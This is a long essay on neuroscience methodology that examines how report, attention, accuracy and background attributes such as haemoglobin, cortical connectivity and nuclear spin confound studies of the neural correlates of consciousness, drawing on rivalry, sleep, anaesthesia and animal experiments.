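Testing whether cells in the temporal lobe follow the image an animal sees or the report it gives requires observing them when the animal makes no report. Hesse and Tsao (2020), in *A new no-report paradigm*, did this with two monkeys that had never learned to report what they saw. The monkeys only had to follow a small spot with their eyes as it jumped around the screen. During rivalry, each eye's picture had its own spot in a different place. A monkey seeing the left eye's picture would generally see and look at only that picture's spot, so the experimenters could infer from its gaze which picture it was seeing. They tested this on six people who followed the spots while pressing buttons to report what they saw. On average, gaze and button presses agreed on 93% of trials.

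Most of the face-selective cells still followed the inferred experience when the monkeys had nothing to report. The share was 57% (200 of 348) in one face region and 73% (153 of 210) in a later one. Both are lower than Logothetis's 90%, but the two teams sampled different cells and used different methods, so the gap doesn't measure how much reporting had contributed to his result.

Hesse and Tsao used the activity of many cells at once to work out which picture the monkey was seeing. They were right on 78% of single trials on average, compared with 95% when the pictures really did change. They could also work out the hidden picture from the same cells. The experience shows up in these face regions only in the pattern across many cells, not in a special group of cells that carries only the experience, which was natural to look for after Logothetis's work.

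The new method introduced new confounds. It used coloured goggles to send a different picture to each eye, so a cell might have been responding to the colour of the spot or to the eye that saw it. Hesse and Tsao swapped the colours and the eyes, and most of the cells kept following the face or the object.

### Frontal activity with and without a button press

The confound matters more for the frontal lobes, because people need them to make decisions and plan movements. In earlier brain imaging studies of rivalry, volunteers pressed a button each time their perception switched, and the scans repeatedly showed frontal activity at the switches. Some researchers took this activity as evidence that the frontal lobes help to produce conscious perception, but it may have come from deciding to press the button and planning the movement.

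In 2014 Stefan Frässle and colleagues tracked what volunteers saw during rivalry without needing them to press a button. *The No-Report Paradigm* explains that the eyes drift along with a moving pattern and then jump back, a reflex called optokinetic nystagmus. If one eye receives a pattern moving left and the other a pattern moving right, the direction of the drift shows which one the person is seeing. The researchers also used pictures of different brightness and inferred which one the person was seeing from the size of the pupil. They scanned volunteers during rivalry and during a "replay", in which they physically switched the image in both eyes to imitate rivalry. In some sessions the volunteers reported each switch, and in others they only watched.

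When volunteers only watched, the difference in frontal activity between rivalry and replay shrank. Frässle and colleagues concluded that the frontal activity was related to introspection and action, not perception. One member of the team later accepted that the conclusion went too far, because it ruled out every role for frontal areas in rivalry except reporting.

Accounts differ on how much activity disappeared. *The exclusionary approach to consciousness* describes a near-total reduction. *Introspection, attention or awareness?* (Zaretskaya and Narinyan, 2014) compares the affected areas with those reported in earlier rivalry studies. The largest drops were in the left superior frontal gyrus and both middle frontal gyri, which overlap only partly with the earlier locations. Activity in the right inferior frontal cortex, which those studies had often implicated, did not fall significantly.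 This region may therefore still have a role in perceptual switches, although the lack of a significant fall doesn't prove that its activity stayed the same.

Zaretskaya and Narinyan also suggest that attention is a hidden variable, since people who only watch probably pay less attention than people who have to report. Activity also fell in several places outside the frontal lobes, which fits a general drop in attention. By the pupil measure, each image stayed in view longer when volunteers only watched, and other research has found the same effect when people attend to something else. Removing the button press may therefore have reduced attention as well as removing the need to report.

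The comparison with replay also cannot reveal brain activity that rivalry and replay both need. A volunteer consciously sees one image give way to another in both conditions, so subtracting the activity in one from the activity in the other cancels what they share, just as it does when comparing faces with houses. Even if the frontal difference had vanished completely, the frontal lobes could still have been necessary for seeing either image.

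Safavi, Kapoor and colleagues, from Logothetis's group, objected to the study on different grounds. In *Is the frontal lobe involved in conscious perception?* (2014), they warned against discarding relevant evidence along with the by-products of perception. They cited recordings from individual cells in the lateral prefrontal cortex that reflect what an animal sees. A scanner measures blood flow, which depends on many thousands of cells. If cells that prefer upward motion lie next to cells that prefer downward motion, a switch in the direction the animal sees will make some cells more active and others less active, so blood flow may hardly change.

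The team later found this arrangement in monkeys. *Decoding internally generated transitions of conscious contents in the prefrontal cortex* describes recordings from 987 prefrontal units (single cells or small clusters) in two monkeys that never reported what they saw. Units with opposite preferences lay close together. During spontaneous rivalry, 76% of the units that preferred one direction of motion fired more, on average, when eye movements indicated that the monkey was seeing that direction, although the difference was statistically significant for only 40%. Among the 46 most selective units, 87% followed the percept.

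Eye movements are a possible confound because they change whenever the percept does. In control experiments, researchers suppressed the monkeys' reflexive eye movements and could still tell from prefrontal activity which direction of motion was on the screen. This shows that the cells respond to the motion itself. However, the control applies more directly to what was on the screen than to what the monkey saw during rivalry.

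These studies suggest that much of the frontal activity in scans of volunteers who reported their experiences came from reporting or the attention it involved. They also suggest that some prefrontal cells reflect the content of experience even without a report. Removal experiments test whether experience needs those cells, and the surgical cases suggest that it doesn't need most of the prefrontal cortex.

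### A brain wave that needed a task

A similar case is the P3b, a positive voltage that electrodes record over the top and back of the head from about a third of a second after a stimulus. In many experiments with masked or faint stimuli, the P3b was strong when volunteers saw the stimulus and weak or absent when they missed it. Supporters of the global neuronal workspace theory, according to which information becomes conscious when the brain broadcasts it widely, took the P3b as a sign of that broadcast.

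In all those experiments the volunteers had to answer a question about the stimulus. Michael Pitts and colleagues changed this in 2012. Their volunteers watched for changes in a ring of discs while short lines in the middle of the screen sometimes formed a square. After the first round, about half said they had noticed no shape. The questioning alerted everyone to the squares, so in the second round they all noticed them while still working on the discs. The squares became the task in the third round, which was the only round in which the P3b appeared.

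| Condition | Notices the stimulus | Needs it for the task | P3b |
|---|---|---|---|
| Older studies, stimulus missed | no | yes | weak or absent |
| Older studies, stimulus seen | yes | yes | strong |
| Pitts, second round | yes | no | absent |

In the first two rows, the P3b looks like a correlate of seeing. The third row, which the older studies lacked, shows that people can see something without producing the wave. Task relevance was a constant in the older studies, not a confound, because the volunteers needed the stimulus for the task whether or not they saw it. The P3b depended on seeing and relevance together, but nobody could tell until someone varied relevance. Ignoring relevance was the same kind of mistake as ignoring haemoglobin, but new instructions were enough to correct it.

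Later studies mostly support this. Michael Cohen and colleagues (2020) showed volunteers masked pictures with and without a reporting task, and the P3b appeared only when they had to report. Nestor (2022) describes the wave as a formerly promising candidate for a neural correlate of consciousness that researchers now associate with task performance, "at least in certain paradigms". Using the same eye reflex as Frässle, Nestor set out to test whether the P3b that accompanies a switch in rivalry also depends on the button press.

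Late brain activity may still matter for consciousness even if the P3b does not. Claire Sergent and colleagues (2021) played sounds that were barely audible over noise. From about a quarter of a second after each sound, the brain's response was either strong or weak, with little in between, even when listeners were not asked to report anything. The workspace theory predicts this all-or-nothing response. The evidence against the P3b as a marker of the broadcast is therefore much stronger than the evidence against the broadcast itself.

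### A test that two rival camps agreed on

The best-known large-scale attempt to remove these confounds comes from the Cogitate Consortium, in which supporters of the workspace theory and integrated information theory worked with neutral researchers. The workspace theory gives the prefrontal cortex a central role. Integrated information theory identifies consciousness with a network's power to influence itself as a whole, and places that network mainly at the back of the cortex. Both sides agreed in advance on what would count as passing or failing, and neutral teams collected and analysed the data.

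*Adversarial testing of global neuronal workspace and integrated information theories of consciousness* (Ferrante, Gorska-Klimowska and colleagues, 2025) reports results from 256 people: 120 had brain scans, 102 had recordings of the brain's magnetic fields, and 34 were patients with electrodes inside the skull. They looked at clear pictures of faces, objects, letters and letter-like shapes, which were turned left, right or to the front and shown for 0.5, 1 or 1.5 seconds. In each block of trials, they watched for two particular targets. In some blocks the targets were a face and an object, which made faces and objects relevant to the task and letters and letter-like shapes irrelevant. In other blocks this was reversed. The direction a picture faced was never relevant to the task.

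To find activity that does not depend on the task, the researchers trained a computer program to tell faces from objects on trials where both were irrelevant to the task, then tested it on trials where both were relevant. With electrodes at the back of the brain, the program was right more than 95% of the time for roughly as long as the picture stayed on. With prefrontal electrodes, it was right about 70% of the time, against 50% for guessing, and only between about 0.2 and 0.4 seconds. The researchers could tell which way a face was pointing from activity at the back of the brain, but mostly not from activity in the prefrontal cortex.

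The results contradicted some predictions of both theories. Workspace theorists had predicted a second burst of prefrontal activity when the picture disappeared, because the content of consciousness changes then as well, but the researchers generally did not find one. Workspace theorists also had to explain why the prefrontal cortex carried so little information about the direction of a face, which people surely see. Integrated information theorists had predicted lasting synchrony between early visual areas and the areas specialised for faces or objects. The researchers did not find it, although responses in parts of the visual cortex did last as long as the picture.

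Svet and Perera Molligoda Arachchige (2026), in *Beyond Cortical Signatures*, argue that poor measurement can't explain the missing burst. The same prefrontal sites responded strongly when a picture appeared, and other areas responded clearly when it disappeared. The consortium declined to name a winner, and workspace theorists have published their own interpretation of the data. They could reply that participants didn't have to notice when a picture disappeared, so its disappearance may not have entered the workspace as a separate event. This would save the theory but make it somewhat less credible, since they had made the prediction and agreed to the test.

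Ferrante and colleagues acknowledge that either camp can also change its claim about where in the brain consciousness arises and keep its mathematical or computational core. Svet and Perera Molligoda Arachchige add that other theories share some of the failed predictions. A failed prediction therefore doesn't identify a single losing theory. For example, some higher-order theories hold that the prefrontal cortex supplies visual content, so the weak prefrontal results count against them too.

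The experiment separated relevance from content very well, but it did so by making every picture easy to see. This makes the failures more convincing, because a faint image can't explain a missing signal. It also means that the participants were conscious of the pictures on essentially every trial. The experiment varied what they saw and for how long, but not whether they saw it, so being conscious of the picture, which is what the theories are about, was a background attribute. The high accuracy at the back of the brain shows that the information is there, but Hesse and Tsao's hidden pictures show that information can be there without the experience.

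The Cogitate Consortium planned a second experiment to vary whether participants see the pictures. According to its *Overview of COGITATE*, participants play an absorbing video game while pictures appear in the background for fairly long periods, and they sometimes fail to see them. *Two stages of processing for visual awareness* describes a similar design that also limits reporting. On a third of the trials, the game paused half a second after the picture appeared, and players said whether they had seen anything. The researchers trained a program on these trials to distinguish seen from unseen pictures, then used it to label the rest. This removes the report from most trials but perhaps not the preparation for it, since players knew the game might pause at any moment. The labels also derive from reports. *Protocol for testing global neuronal workspace and integrated information theories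 of consciousness* (Gibbons, McBride and colleagues, 2026) sets out how to test the two theories in monkeys and mice.

### Equal accuracy, unequal awareness

People usually do better at a task when they consciously see the stimulus. If an experimenter compares "seen" with "not seen" trials, the volunteer will also have been more accurate on the seen ones, and some of the extra brain activity may come from processing the stimulus better. Vanhoyland and colleagues' recordings illustrate the problem. In one part of their experiment a picture appeared for 16 milliseconds and a mask followed. At one site, cells that preferred a certain category responded 59% more strongly to it when patients perceived it. But the researchers sorted the trials by whether patients correctly reported the picture, so a stronger response could go with awareness, with accuracy or with both. (They did rule out one alternative: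 activity just before the picture did not predict whether the patient would perceive it, which speaks against lapses of attention.)

People with blindsight can respond accurately to things they report not seeing, but blindsight results from brain damage. Hakwan Lau and Richard Passingham wanted to separate accuracy from awareness in healthy people. In their 2006 experiment, a square or a diamond appeared briefly, followed by a larger shape that masked it. Volunteers said which shape had appeared first and then whether they had seen it or were guessing. With this kind of mask, accuracy is fairly high when the delay between the shape and the mask is very short, drops as the delay grows, and then rises again. People are therefore equally accurate at certain pairs of delays, one short and one long.

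Lau and Passingham compared two delays, roughly 30 and 100 milliseconds. Volunteers were about equally accurate at both but more often said they had seen the shape at the longer one. The difference between brain scans from the two conditions was in the upper outer part of the left prefrontal cortex. The researchers took this as evidence that the region is involved in awareness itself and not in how well people perform.

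Matching accuracy brought back a confound that rivalry had removed, because volunteers no longer saw the same display in both conditions. Accuracy was equal only because the mask came at different times. Ali Jannati and Vincent Di Lollo argued in 2012 that the difference in awareness came from a change in criterion. On their view, changing the delay between the shape and the mask gives people different grounds for saying "seen", and a volunteer may use the word differently in the two conditions. Prefrontal activity might then reflect the judgement that something was seen, which would make it another kind of report.

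Navindra Persaud and colleagues (2011) applied the same idea to a patient with blindsight in half of his visual field. They made the stimuli in his sighted half fainter until he was no more accurate there than in the blind half. Even with accuracy matched, prefrontal and parietal areas were more active when he saw the stimuli consciously. This comparison is useful because the difference in awareness was much larger than in Lau and Passingham's volunteers. But the stimuli again differed between the conditions, and they first reached different halves of the brain, one of which was damaged.

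In rivalry studies, the report changes while the image stays constant. Matching studies keep accuracy constant but let the display vary. Neither kind is decisive alone, but if the same brain activity accompanied awareness in both, it would be hard to explain that activity by the display or accuracy. Prefrontal activity comes close to meeting this standard as a correlate of reported awareness. However, Lau and Passingham's volunteers and Persaud's patient all had to judge their own awareness, so these two studies cannot separate awareness from that judgement.

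### The ability to respond

Studies that compare wakefulness with sleep or anaesthesia have often linked being conscious at all to a broad network of frontal and parietal areas. But someone who falls asleep or receives an anaesthetic also stops responding and loses alertness, and their brain chemistry changes. An anaesthetic may also alter areas that have nothing to do with consciousness.

Francesca Siclari and colleagues (2017) avoided most of these differences by making comparisons within the same stage of sleep. People woken from non-rapid eye movement (NREM) sleep sometimes say they were just having an experience and sometimes say they were not. In both cases, they were lying still and doing no task. The researchers recorded brain activity through 256 electrodes on the scalp, woke people many times a night, and asked what had been going through their minds. They then compared the last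 stretch of sleep before awakenings when people reported an experience with the last stretch before awakenings when they reported none.

When sleepers reported an experience, including in rapid eye movement sleep, slow electrical activity had been lower in an area towards the back of the cortex, where the parietal, temporal and occipital lobes meet. Faster activity in this area was related to dream content such as faces, places, movement or speech, while thought-like experiences were related to activity in a frontal region. In a final experiment, the researchers used live recordings to predict whether a sleeper would report a dream, and they were right about 87% of the time. The broad frontal and parietal network from the older comparisons therefore seems to reflect being awake as much as being conscious.

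Not everyone has been able to repeat the prediction. In the 2020 Dream Catcher experiment, one team collected recordings from NREM sleep and another, without seeing the reports, tried to tell which came from dreamers. The second team did no better than chance using the strength of the signal at different frequencies. The evidence looks better in the larger DREAM database, published in 2025, which pools 20 datasets with 2,643 awakenings of 505 people. Features of those recordings predicted reports of experience in both REM and NREM sleep. This supports the general finding that brain activity during sleep contains usable signs of dreaming, but it doesn't by itself confirm the exact region.

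Memory remains a confound, because a person who had a dream and forgot it at once would say there had been none. Siclari and colleagues counted separately the cases in which people felt they had been dreaming but could not recall what about. This identifies partly forgotten dreams, but not those forgotten completely. Depth of sleep is another confound, because sleep becomes lighter and deeper from minute to minute even within one stage. Slow activity is the usual measure of that depth, so less of it at the back of the brain might mean either that this region was producing an experience or that it was closer to waking up.

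Annalotta Scheinin and colleagues (2021) did something similar with anaesthesia. They gave 39 healthy men one of two drugs until the men stopped responding, then roused them while keeping the dose constant. A man could be unresponsive one moment and talking the next, so the dose could not explain the difference between the brain scans. With both drugs, the scans differed in the thalamus, the cingulate cortex and the angular gyri. Sleep gave comparable results.

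When they woke, most of the men described dreams or other experiences from the time when they had not been responding. The experiment had therefore removed their awareness of their surroundings, usually without removing consciousness. If Scheinin and colleagues had not asked the men what they had experienced, they might have reported a difference in awareness of the surroundings as the difference between consciousness and unconsciousness.

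### Whether removing the report removes too little or too much

Removing the report from an experiment does not stop people from thinking about what they see. *Feedback information transfer in the human brain reflects bistable perception* notes that observers in its rivalry-like experiment, who viewed the image passively, may still have reasoned about it and its changes. Block calls this the problem of the bored monkey. An animal with nothing to do but watch two alternating images may well think about them, and prefrontal activity that tracks the images could come from those thoughts. This weakens the evidence from Kapoor and colleagues' prefrontal recordings, because removing the report removed only one of the things that may follow an experience.

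Substitutes for reports have limits too. Hesse and Tsao note that pupil size also varies with arousal and surprise, and that the reflex Frässle used persists in monkeys given a low dose of the anaesthetic ketamine, when their conscious perception is diminished. Researchers also trust these measures because they agree with people's reports, so a gaze that matches button presses on 93% of trials is only as good a guide to experience as the button presses are. Like button presses, these measures reduce experience to a choice between two images. Yilmaz, Pabel and colleagues (2025) object in *The complexity of human subjective experience during binocular rivalry* that experience is richer than such fixed categories allow. If viewers often see mixtures and fragments, an experimenter who labels every moment "face" or "object" will get some of the labels wrong.

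Other critics worry that these experiments remove part of consciousness itself. Zaretskaya and Narinyan ask whether anyone can be aware of something without reflecting on it, since some accounts treat self-awareness as essential to consciousness. On those accounts, frontal activity that disappears when volunteers stop introspecting might be necessary for consciousness. People who reject those accounts will call the same activity a by-product. The scans can't settle this disagreement, because both sides expect the activity to fall when introspection stops.

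Mckilliam, who counts abilities such as planning as part of an overall state of consciousness, makes a related objection to comparing dreaming with dreamless sleep. A sleeper lacks most of these abilities whether dreaming or not, so the comparison treats them as confounds and removes them from the result. He asks whether it would be worth giving a patient a treatment that restored rich perception but not the ability to plan, reason or hope. This is a good reason for doctors to study these abilities, but a weaker reason to count them as conditions for having any experience, because dreamers apparently have experiences with few of them.

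Whether to call an attribute a confound depends partly on what the researcher wants to explain. An experiment that separates experience from planning and reporting, even incompletely, is progress for a researcher asking whether the subject experiences anything at all. The same experiment leaves out part of the answer if the researcher wants to know what waking human consciousness involves. Researchers should decide which question they are asking before they look at the data.

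Even the strictest of these experiments doesn't vary whether a conscious state is available for use, for instance in a report. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy distinguishes this availability from actual use. Frässle's passive viewers didn't report the switches, but they could have. A theory that a state is conscious only if it is available for reasoning and action therefore fits the results equally well whether or not viewers pressed a button.

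Jan Brascamp and colleagues (2015) also tried to make changes in perception unavailable for thought and report. They showed the two eyes patterns of moving dots so alike that viewers could not tell when perception switched between them. The frontal and parietal activity that usually accompanies a switch was negligible. This avoids the bored monkey problem, because viewers cannot think about a change they cannot detect. But if they could not detect it, it is unclear whether their experience changed or only which eye's dots the brain was using.

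## Which background attributes have experimenters managed to vary?

Experimenters separated the P3b from seeing just by changing the instructions they gave volunteers. To vary an attribute that every subject shares, such as haemoglobin, they usually have to change the subject's body. Gamez argues that a large enough change also destroys the means of measuring consciousness.

Gamez calls a normally working adult human brain a "platinum standard" system, meaning that researchers assume it is conscious and trust its reports. In his terms, an experiment is natural if the brain keeps this status throughout. Recording from the brain with electrodes is natural, and so is smearing chocolate sauce on the volunteer's face (his example). An unnatural experiment turns the brain into something that the original assumption doesn't cover. His examples include replacing haemoglobin with an artificial blood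 substitute, removing the glia and replacing neurons with chips. If a woman with artificial blood said she could see a red square, her report might show that seeing doesn't need haemoglobin, or it might come from a body that still talks but no longer has experiences. Researchers who decided to trust such reports would be assuming what they wanted to test.

The line between natural and unnatural isn't sharp, though. Someone who gives blood loses about a tenth of their haemoglobin, and nobody doubts their reports afterwards. Experimenters can therefore vary some background attributes to a limited extent before subjects' reports become doubtful.

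### Haemoglobin in awake volunteers

The closest real counterpart to Gamez's blood experiment comes from doctors who wanted to know when anaemic patients need a transfusion. In *Acute Severe Isovolemic Anemia Impairs Cognitive Function and Memory in Humans* (2000), Weiskopf, Kramer and colleagues drew blood from nine healthy volunteers and replaced it with fluid that contained no red cells. The volunteers' haemoglobin fell from about 14 grams per decilitre to 7, then 6, then 5, while they stayed awake and took computerised tests. At 7 their scores didn't change. At 6 they were slower on some tests, including adding numbers, but no less accurate. At 5 they were slower still, and their memory was also worse. These effects wore off when the researchers returned the blood.

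Losing haemoglobin also reduces the oxygen supply, so either could have caused the slowing. To separate the two, Weiskopf, Feiner and colleagues lowered the haemoglobin of 31 volunteers to about 5.7 g/dL in a 2002 study. When the volunteers breathed oxygen instead of air, their speed and memory recovered, although their haemoglobin was still as low. Haemoglobin leaving the lungs is almost fully loaded with oxygen even when people breathe ordinary air, so most of the extra oxygen dissolves in the plasma. Losing haemoglobin therefore seems to have impaired the volunteers because it left them short of oxygen.

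Both studies were designed to measure reaction times and memory, not consciousness, but the volunteers were clearly conscious, since they followed instructions and could describe how they felt. (In a related study by Toy and colleagues, volunteers said they had less energy.) People can evidently be conscious with about a third of the usual haemoglobin, but this doesn't establish that they could be conscious with none.

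Going much lower in people would be dangerous. Carson and colleagues (2002) studied 300 surgical patients who refused transfusions, usually on religious grounds. None of the patients whose lowest haemoglobin was between 7.1 and 8 died, but about a third died when it was between 4.1 and 5, and all died when it was 2 or below. Survival is a poor measure of consciousness, and these patients had other illnesses too, but the risk of death is why no one has taken healthy volunteers to the lowest levels.

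Many blood substitutes don't solve this problem because they contain haemoglobin. Hemopure, for example, is cow haemoglobin extracted from red cells and chemically linked together. A patient who receives it has lost red cells but still has haemoglobin. A better test uses perfluorocarbons, inert liquids that dissolve large amounts of oxygen. In the 1970s Robert Geyer replaced nearly all of rats' blood with a perfluorocarbon emulsion and kept them in an oxygen-rich atmosphere. These "bloodless" rats survived and behaved much like other rats while they made new red cells. Doctors have also given perfluorocarbons to severely anaemic people, but only to supplement their remaining haemoglobin.

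Geyer's rats come close to filling the missing column in the table for the activity and haemoglobin, where the activity occurs without haemoglobin. Anyone who thinks an ordinary rat is conscious has little reason to think it stopped being conscious during the few days its blood was white. The evidence is still only behavioural, so a committed sceptic could say that the rats had become unconscious but kept moving about. The removal was also incomplete, because some neurons and glia make small amounts of haemoglobin. Even so, haemoglobin now looks like the heart in Chalmers's example, in that it matters for what it supplies and can be replaced by something else that supplies it.

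### Gold foil and tantalum wire

Electric fields are harder to remove than blood, because active neurons produce them. In the mid-twentieth century, the psychologist Wolfgang Köhler proposed that seeing a shape depends on electric currents that spread through the tissue of the visual cortex, much as they would through salt water. In his theory, nerve fibres deliver the signals that set up the pattern of current, but the experience corresponds to the pattern itself, which has the same structure as the shape the person sees.

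If vision depends on electric currents flowing through the visual cortex, a piece of metal placed there should distort what an animal sees, because metal conducts electricity far better than brain tissue and would divert the currents. Lashley, Chow and Semmes (1951), in *An Examination of the Electrical Field Theory of Cerebral Integration*, laid strips of gold foil on the visual cortex of one monkey and stuck gold pins into that of another. Both monkeys could still tell apart visual patterns they had learned before the operation.

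Testing two monkeys on a few simple patterns left room for doubt, since a distorted triangle may still look quite different from a distorted circle. Sperry, Miner and Myers (1955) therefore set a harder task in *Visual Pattern Perception Following Subpial Slicing and Tantalum Wire Implantations in the Visual Cortex*, training cats to pick out a triangle from figures that resembled it more and more closely. They then pushed many short pieces of tantalum wire into the visual cortex of some cats and made a criss-cross of cuts through that of others. The cuts severed the fibres that run sideways within the cortex but spared most of those running up and down. The cats still performed well, even with very similar figures. In a companion study, Sperry and Miner inserted plates of mica, which blocks current, whereas tantalum conducts it, and the cats again did well.

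If the shape of the currents had to match the shape of the triangle, the cats should have failed. Köhler didn't accept that these experiments refuted him. A defender of the theory can point out that the experimenters inferred the distortion from the properties of metal and mica instead of mapping the currents in the operated animals. The currents might also have flowed around the obstacles and kept their overall form. But it would be odd if wires, cuts and insulating plates all left a fine-grained pattern intact, and I think most readers have rightly taken the evidence to count heavily against Köhler's version of the theory.

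The experiments measured only the cats' performance, and blindsight is a reason not to equate performance with experience. It would be a strange coincidence if the metal abolished the cats' experience and left their fine discrimination intact, but the experiments can't rule that out. They also changed the shape of the electric fields in the cortex without removing them, so a theory that requires only a field of some kind survives. Johnjoe McFadden's more recent theory, for example, ties consciousness to the field that many neurons produce when they fire together, and that field needn't have the shape of the thing seen.

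### Xenon with and without nuclear spin

Many atomic nuclei have spin, a quantum property that makes them act like tiny magnets. Ordinary hydrogen nuclei have it, and the brain is mostly water, so every subject has had nuclei with spin in their brain. Nuclear spin is a candidate for a condition of consciousness because some physicists suspect that consciousness depends on quantum processes.

Experimenters can vary nuclear spin in an anaesthetic by using different isotopes of xenon. Xenon is a chemically inert gas with nine stable isotopes, which differ in their number of neutrons, and only two of them have nuclear spin. In *Nuclear Spin Attenuates the Anesthetic Potency of Xenon Isotopes in Mice*, Li, Lu and colleagues (2018) divided 80 male mice into four groups and gave each group a different isotope. Because xenon is a weak anaesthetic, the mice also breathed 0.5% isoflurane, a stronger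 one. The researchers looked for the concentration of xenon at which half the mice lost the righting reflex, meaning that they failed to turn over within ten seconds of being put on their backs. The researchers then calculated how much xenon would have been needed without isoflurane.

| Isotope | Nuclear spin | Xenon needed with isoflurane | Xenon needed alone (calculated) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Xenon 132 | 0 | 15% | 70% |
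| Xenon 134 | 0 | 16% | 72% |
| Xenon 131 | 3/2 | 22% | 99% |
| Xenon 129 | 1/2 | 23% | 105% |

According to the calculated figures, mice needed 40 to 50% more xenon when its nuclei had spin. In *Radical pairs may play a role in xenon-induced general anesthesia*, Smith, Zadeh Haghighi and colleagues (2021) give this difference as relative potencies of 0.71 for xenon 131 and 0.67 for xenon 129, compared with 1 for xenon 132, which has no nuclear spin.

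The two isotopes with spin are also the two lightest in the experiment, so mass could also explain the difference in dose. That is unlikely, because xenon 131 and 132 differ in mass by less than 1%, yet the required dose drops sharply from 131 to 132 and hardly changes between the two isotopes with spin or between the two without it. Testing xenon 130, which has no spin and is lighter than xenon 131, would check this directly.

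Li and colleagues suggest that xenon with spin takes part in conscious processing and so partly counteracts its own effect. In *Testing the Conjecture That Quantum Processes Create Conscious Experience*, Neven, Zalcman and colleagues (2024) propose that an experience arises whenever a quantum superposition forms. They find Li and colleagues' suggestion suggestive because nuclei with spin might contribute to larger superpositions. But they treat the finding as unconfirmed, noting that many biomedical results fail to replicate and that a righting reflex reveals little about how xenon works. They planned to repeat the test on fruit flies and brain organoids, small pieces of neural tissue grown from stem cells. Organoids would allow better measurements of neural activity, but it is even less certain that an organoid has any experience to lose than that a mouse does.

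A difference in dose could also arise before the gas affects the brain's activity. Wang and Ozturk (2026), in *Xenon Anesthesia and Nuclear Spin Effects in Chiral Systems*, call the consciousness interpretation speculative and offer a model in which spin affects how easily xenon passes through biological molecules. Many of these molecules are chiral, meaning they come in a left-handed or right-handed form, and chiral molecules can filter electrons by their spin. If they affect xenon nuclei in a similar way, less of the xenon with spin may accumulate where it acts. The model reproduces an increase of about 50% in the required dose, but Wang and Ozturk chose some of its values to fit the mouse data, and the effect practically vanishes if the assumed interaction is less than half as strong. The model shows that the result doesn't require quantum consciousness, but it doesn't establish that the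 filtering takes place.

They suggest measuring whether the xenon isotopes dissolve differently in oil or bind differently to a receptor protein. Neither test needs a conscious animal. Isoflurane could also complicate the result, because small amounts of xenon might displace it from the receptor and weaken its effect.

Li and colleagues varied the nuclear spin of a gas that mice inhaled, but they didn't alter the nuclei in the mice's brains, where hydrogen had the same spin in all four groups. The experiment could show that spin influences anaesthesia, but even a perfect replication couldn't show that a brain without nuclear spin would be unconscious.

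### Cortex cut off from the rest of the brain

Hemispherotomy is an operation for severe epilepsy, mostly in children. To stop seizures spreading, surgeons cut the fibres that link the diseased cortex to the brainstem, the thalamus, other deep structures and the opposite hemisphere. They leave the cortex in the skull with its blood supply. The rest of the brain continues to support a waking, talking child. The isolated cortex, which may be an entire hemisphere, has living neurons and haemoglobin and developed as part of a human brain. It can no longer control the body, and at most it receives signals about smells.

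The child's isolated cortex is a much better test of isolation than a slice in a dish, but it can't report experiences. When the child says "I'm awake", the words come from the connected hemisphere, so nothing the child says would reveal whether the isolated cortex had experiences. Researchers can only compare its activity with brain activity in people who can report.

Brain scans have not settled whether a surgically isolated hemisphere is conscious. In *Complete hemispherotomy leads to lateralized functional organization and lower level of consciousness* (2020), Blauwblomme, Demertzi and colleagues inferred a reduced level of consciousness in the isolated hemisphere. A later scanning study found that the hemisphere's networks persisted, including one active during daydreaming, and raised the possibility of an "island of awareness". These networks can also persist under general anaesthesia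 and in deep sleep, so finding them doesn't show that the hemisphere is conscious.

*Hemispherotomy leads to persistent sleep-like slow waves in the isolated cortex* (Colombo, Favaro and colleagues, 2025) reports electrical recordings from ten awake children before and after surgery. Surgeons disconnected an entire hemisphere in seven children and a large area at the back and side of one hemisphere in the other three. The researchers excluded epileptic discharges and measured how steeply the strength of the signal fell as frequency increased. The fall is usually steeper in deep sleep and under many anaesthetics than in wakefulness.

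After surgery, it was steeper in the isolated cortex than in the matching area on the other side in all ten children. Compared with recordings from 44 healthy children, the isolated cortex fell between the two deeper stages of non-REM sleep, while the connected side looked awake. The pattern lasted for as long as the researchers had recordings, up to about three years after the operation. It differed from ordinary sleep in that the slow waves were smaller and longer than in sleeping children, and there were no spindles, which are brief bursts that depend on the thalamus.

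The opposite hemisphere is a useful control because it also lost its connections to the isolated cortex, yet its activity did not slow significantly. This suggests that the slowing comes from losing input from beneath the cortex rather than from losing contact with the other hemisphere. That explanation fits the results of Bremer's cuts through the brainstem, but hemispherotomy severs so many connections at once that we can't tell which ones matter.

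Colombo and colleagues interpret the slow activity as provisional evidence of absent or reduced awareness. However, researchers calibrated the measure on people whose cortex was connected to the rest of the brain, so connection was a background attribute. Slow waves might accompany unconsciousness in connected brains but not in isolated cortex, and isolated cortex cannot report whether it is conscious. There are exceptions even in connected brains. People with Angelman syndrome, a genetic disorder, can be conscious with prominent slow waves, and people woken from non-REM sleep sometimes report dreams.

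Activity in the diseased cortex was already slightly slower than on the other side before surgery, so disease may have contributed to the final state, though it can't easily explain the large change after the operation. Colombo and colleagues suggest recording from inside the skull, since electrodes on the scalp can miss small areas of wake-like activity. Where the connection from the nose survives, they also suggest testing whether the isolated cortex responds differently to familiar and unfamiliar smells, which would show that it processes smells but not necessarily that it supports experience.

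If the isolated cortex is unconscious, then cortical tissue and a blood supply are not together sufficient for consciousness in that condition. But the cortex lost both its connections and its wake-like activity in the operation, so it is still unknown whether wake-like activity would be sufficient without the connections. To find out, someone would have to restore that activity in isolated cortex, and would then face the same problem of determining whether the cortex was conscious.

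### Crows and worms

Evolution has varied some attributes that surgeons couldn't safely remove. For instance, the biologist Johan Ruud reported in 1954 that Antarctic icefish, which are vertebrates, have no haemoglobin in their blood. They live in very cold water, which holds a lot of oxygen, and enough of it dissolves in their blood to keep them alive. If icefish are conscious, then blood haemoglobin isn't necessary for consciousness, but researchers disagree about whether any fish are conscious.

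Crows are a better-studied case. They lack the six-layered cortex that covers most of a mammal's brain, but they have a large forebrain and can learn complicated tasks. Nieder, Wagener and Rinnert (2020), in *A Neural Correlate of Sensory Consciousness in a Corvid Bird*, trained two carrion crows to report whether a faint visual stimulus had appeared. After a delay, a coloured cue signalled whether the crow should answer "yes" by moving its head or by keeping still, so the crow couldn't plan its movement during the delay.

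The researchers recorded from single neurons in the nidopallium caudolaterale, a forebrain area that some biologists compare to the prefrontal cortex. Soon after the stimulus, many neurons responded according to its brightness. Later in the delay, the activity of more of them predicted whether the crow would report seeing something, including when the same faint stimulus led to different answers. Experiments in monkeys have found similar results, although crow and monkey brains have very different structures.

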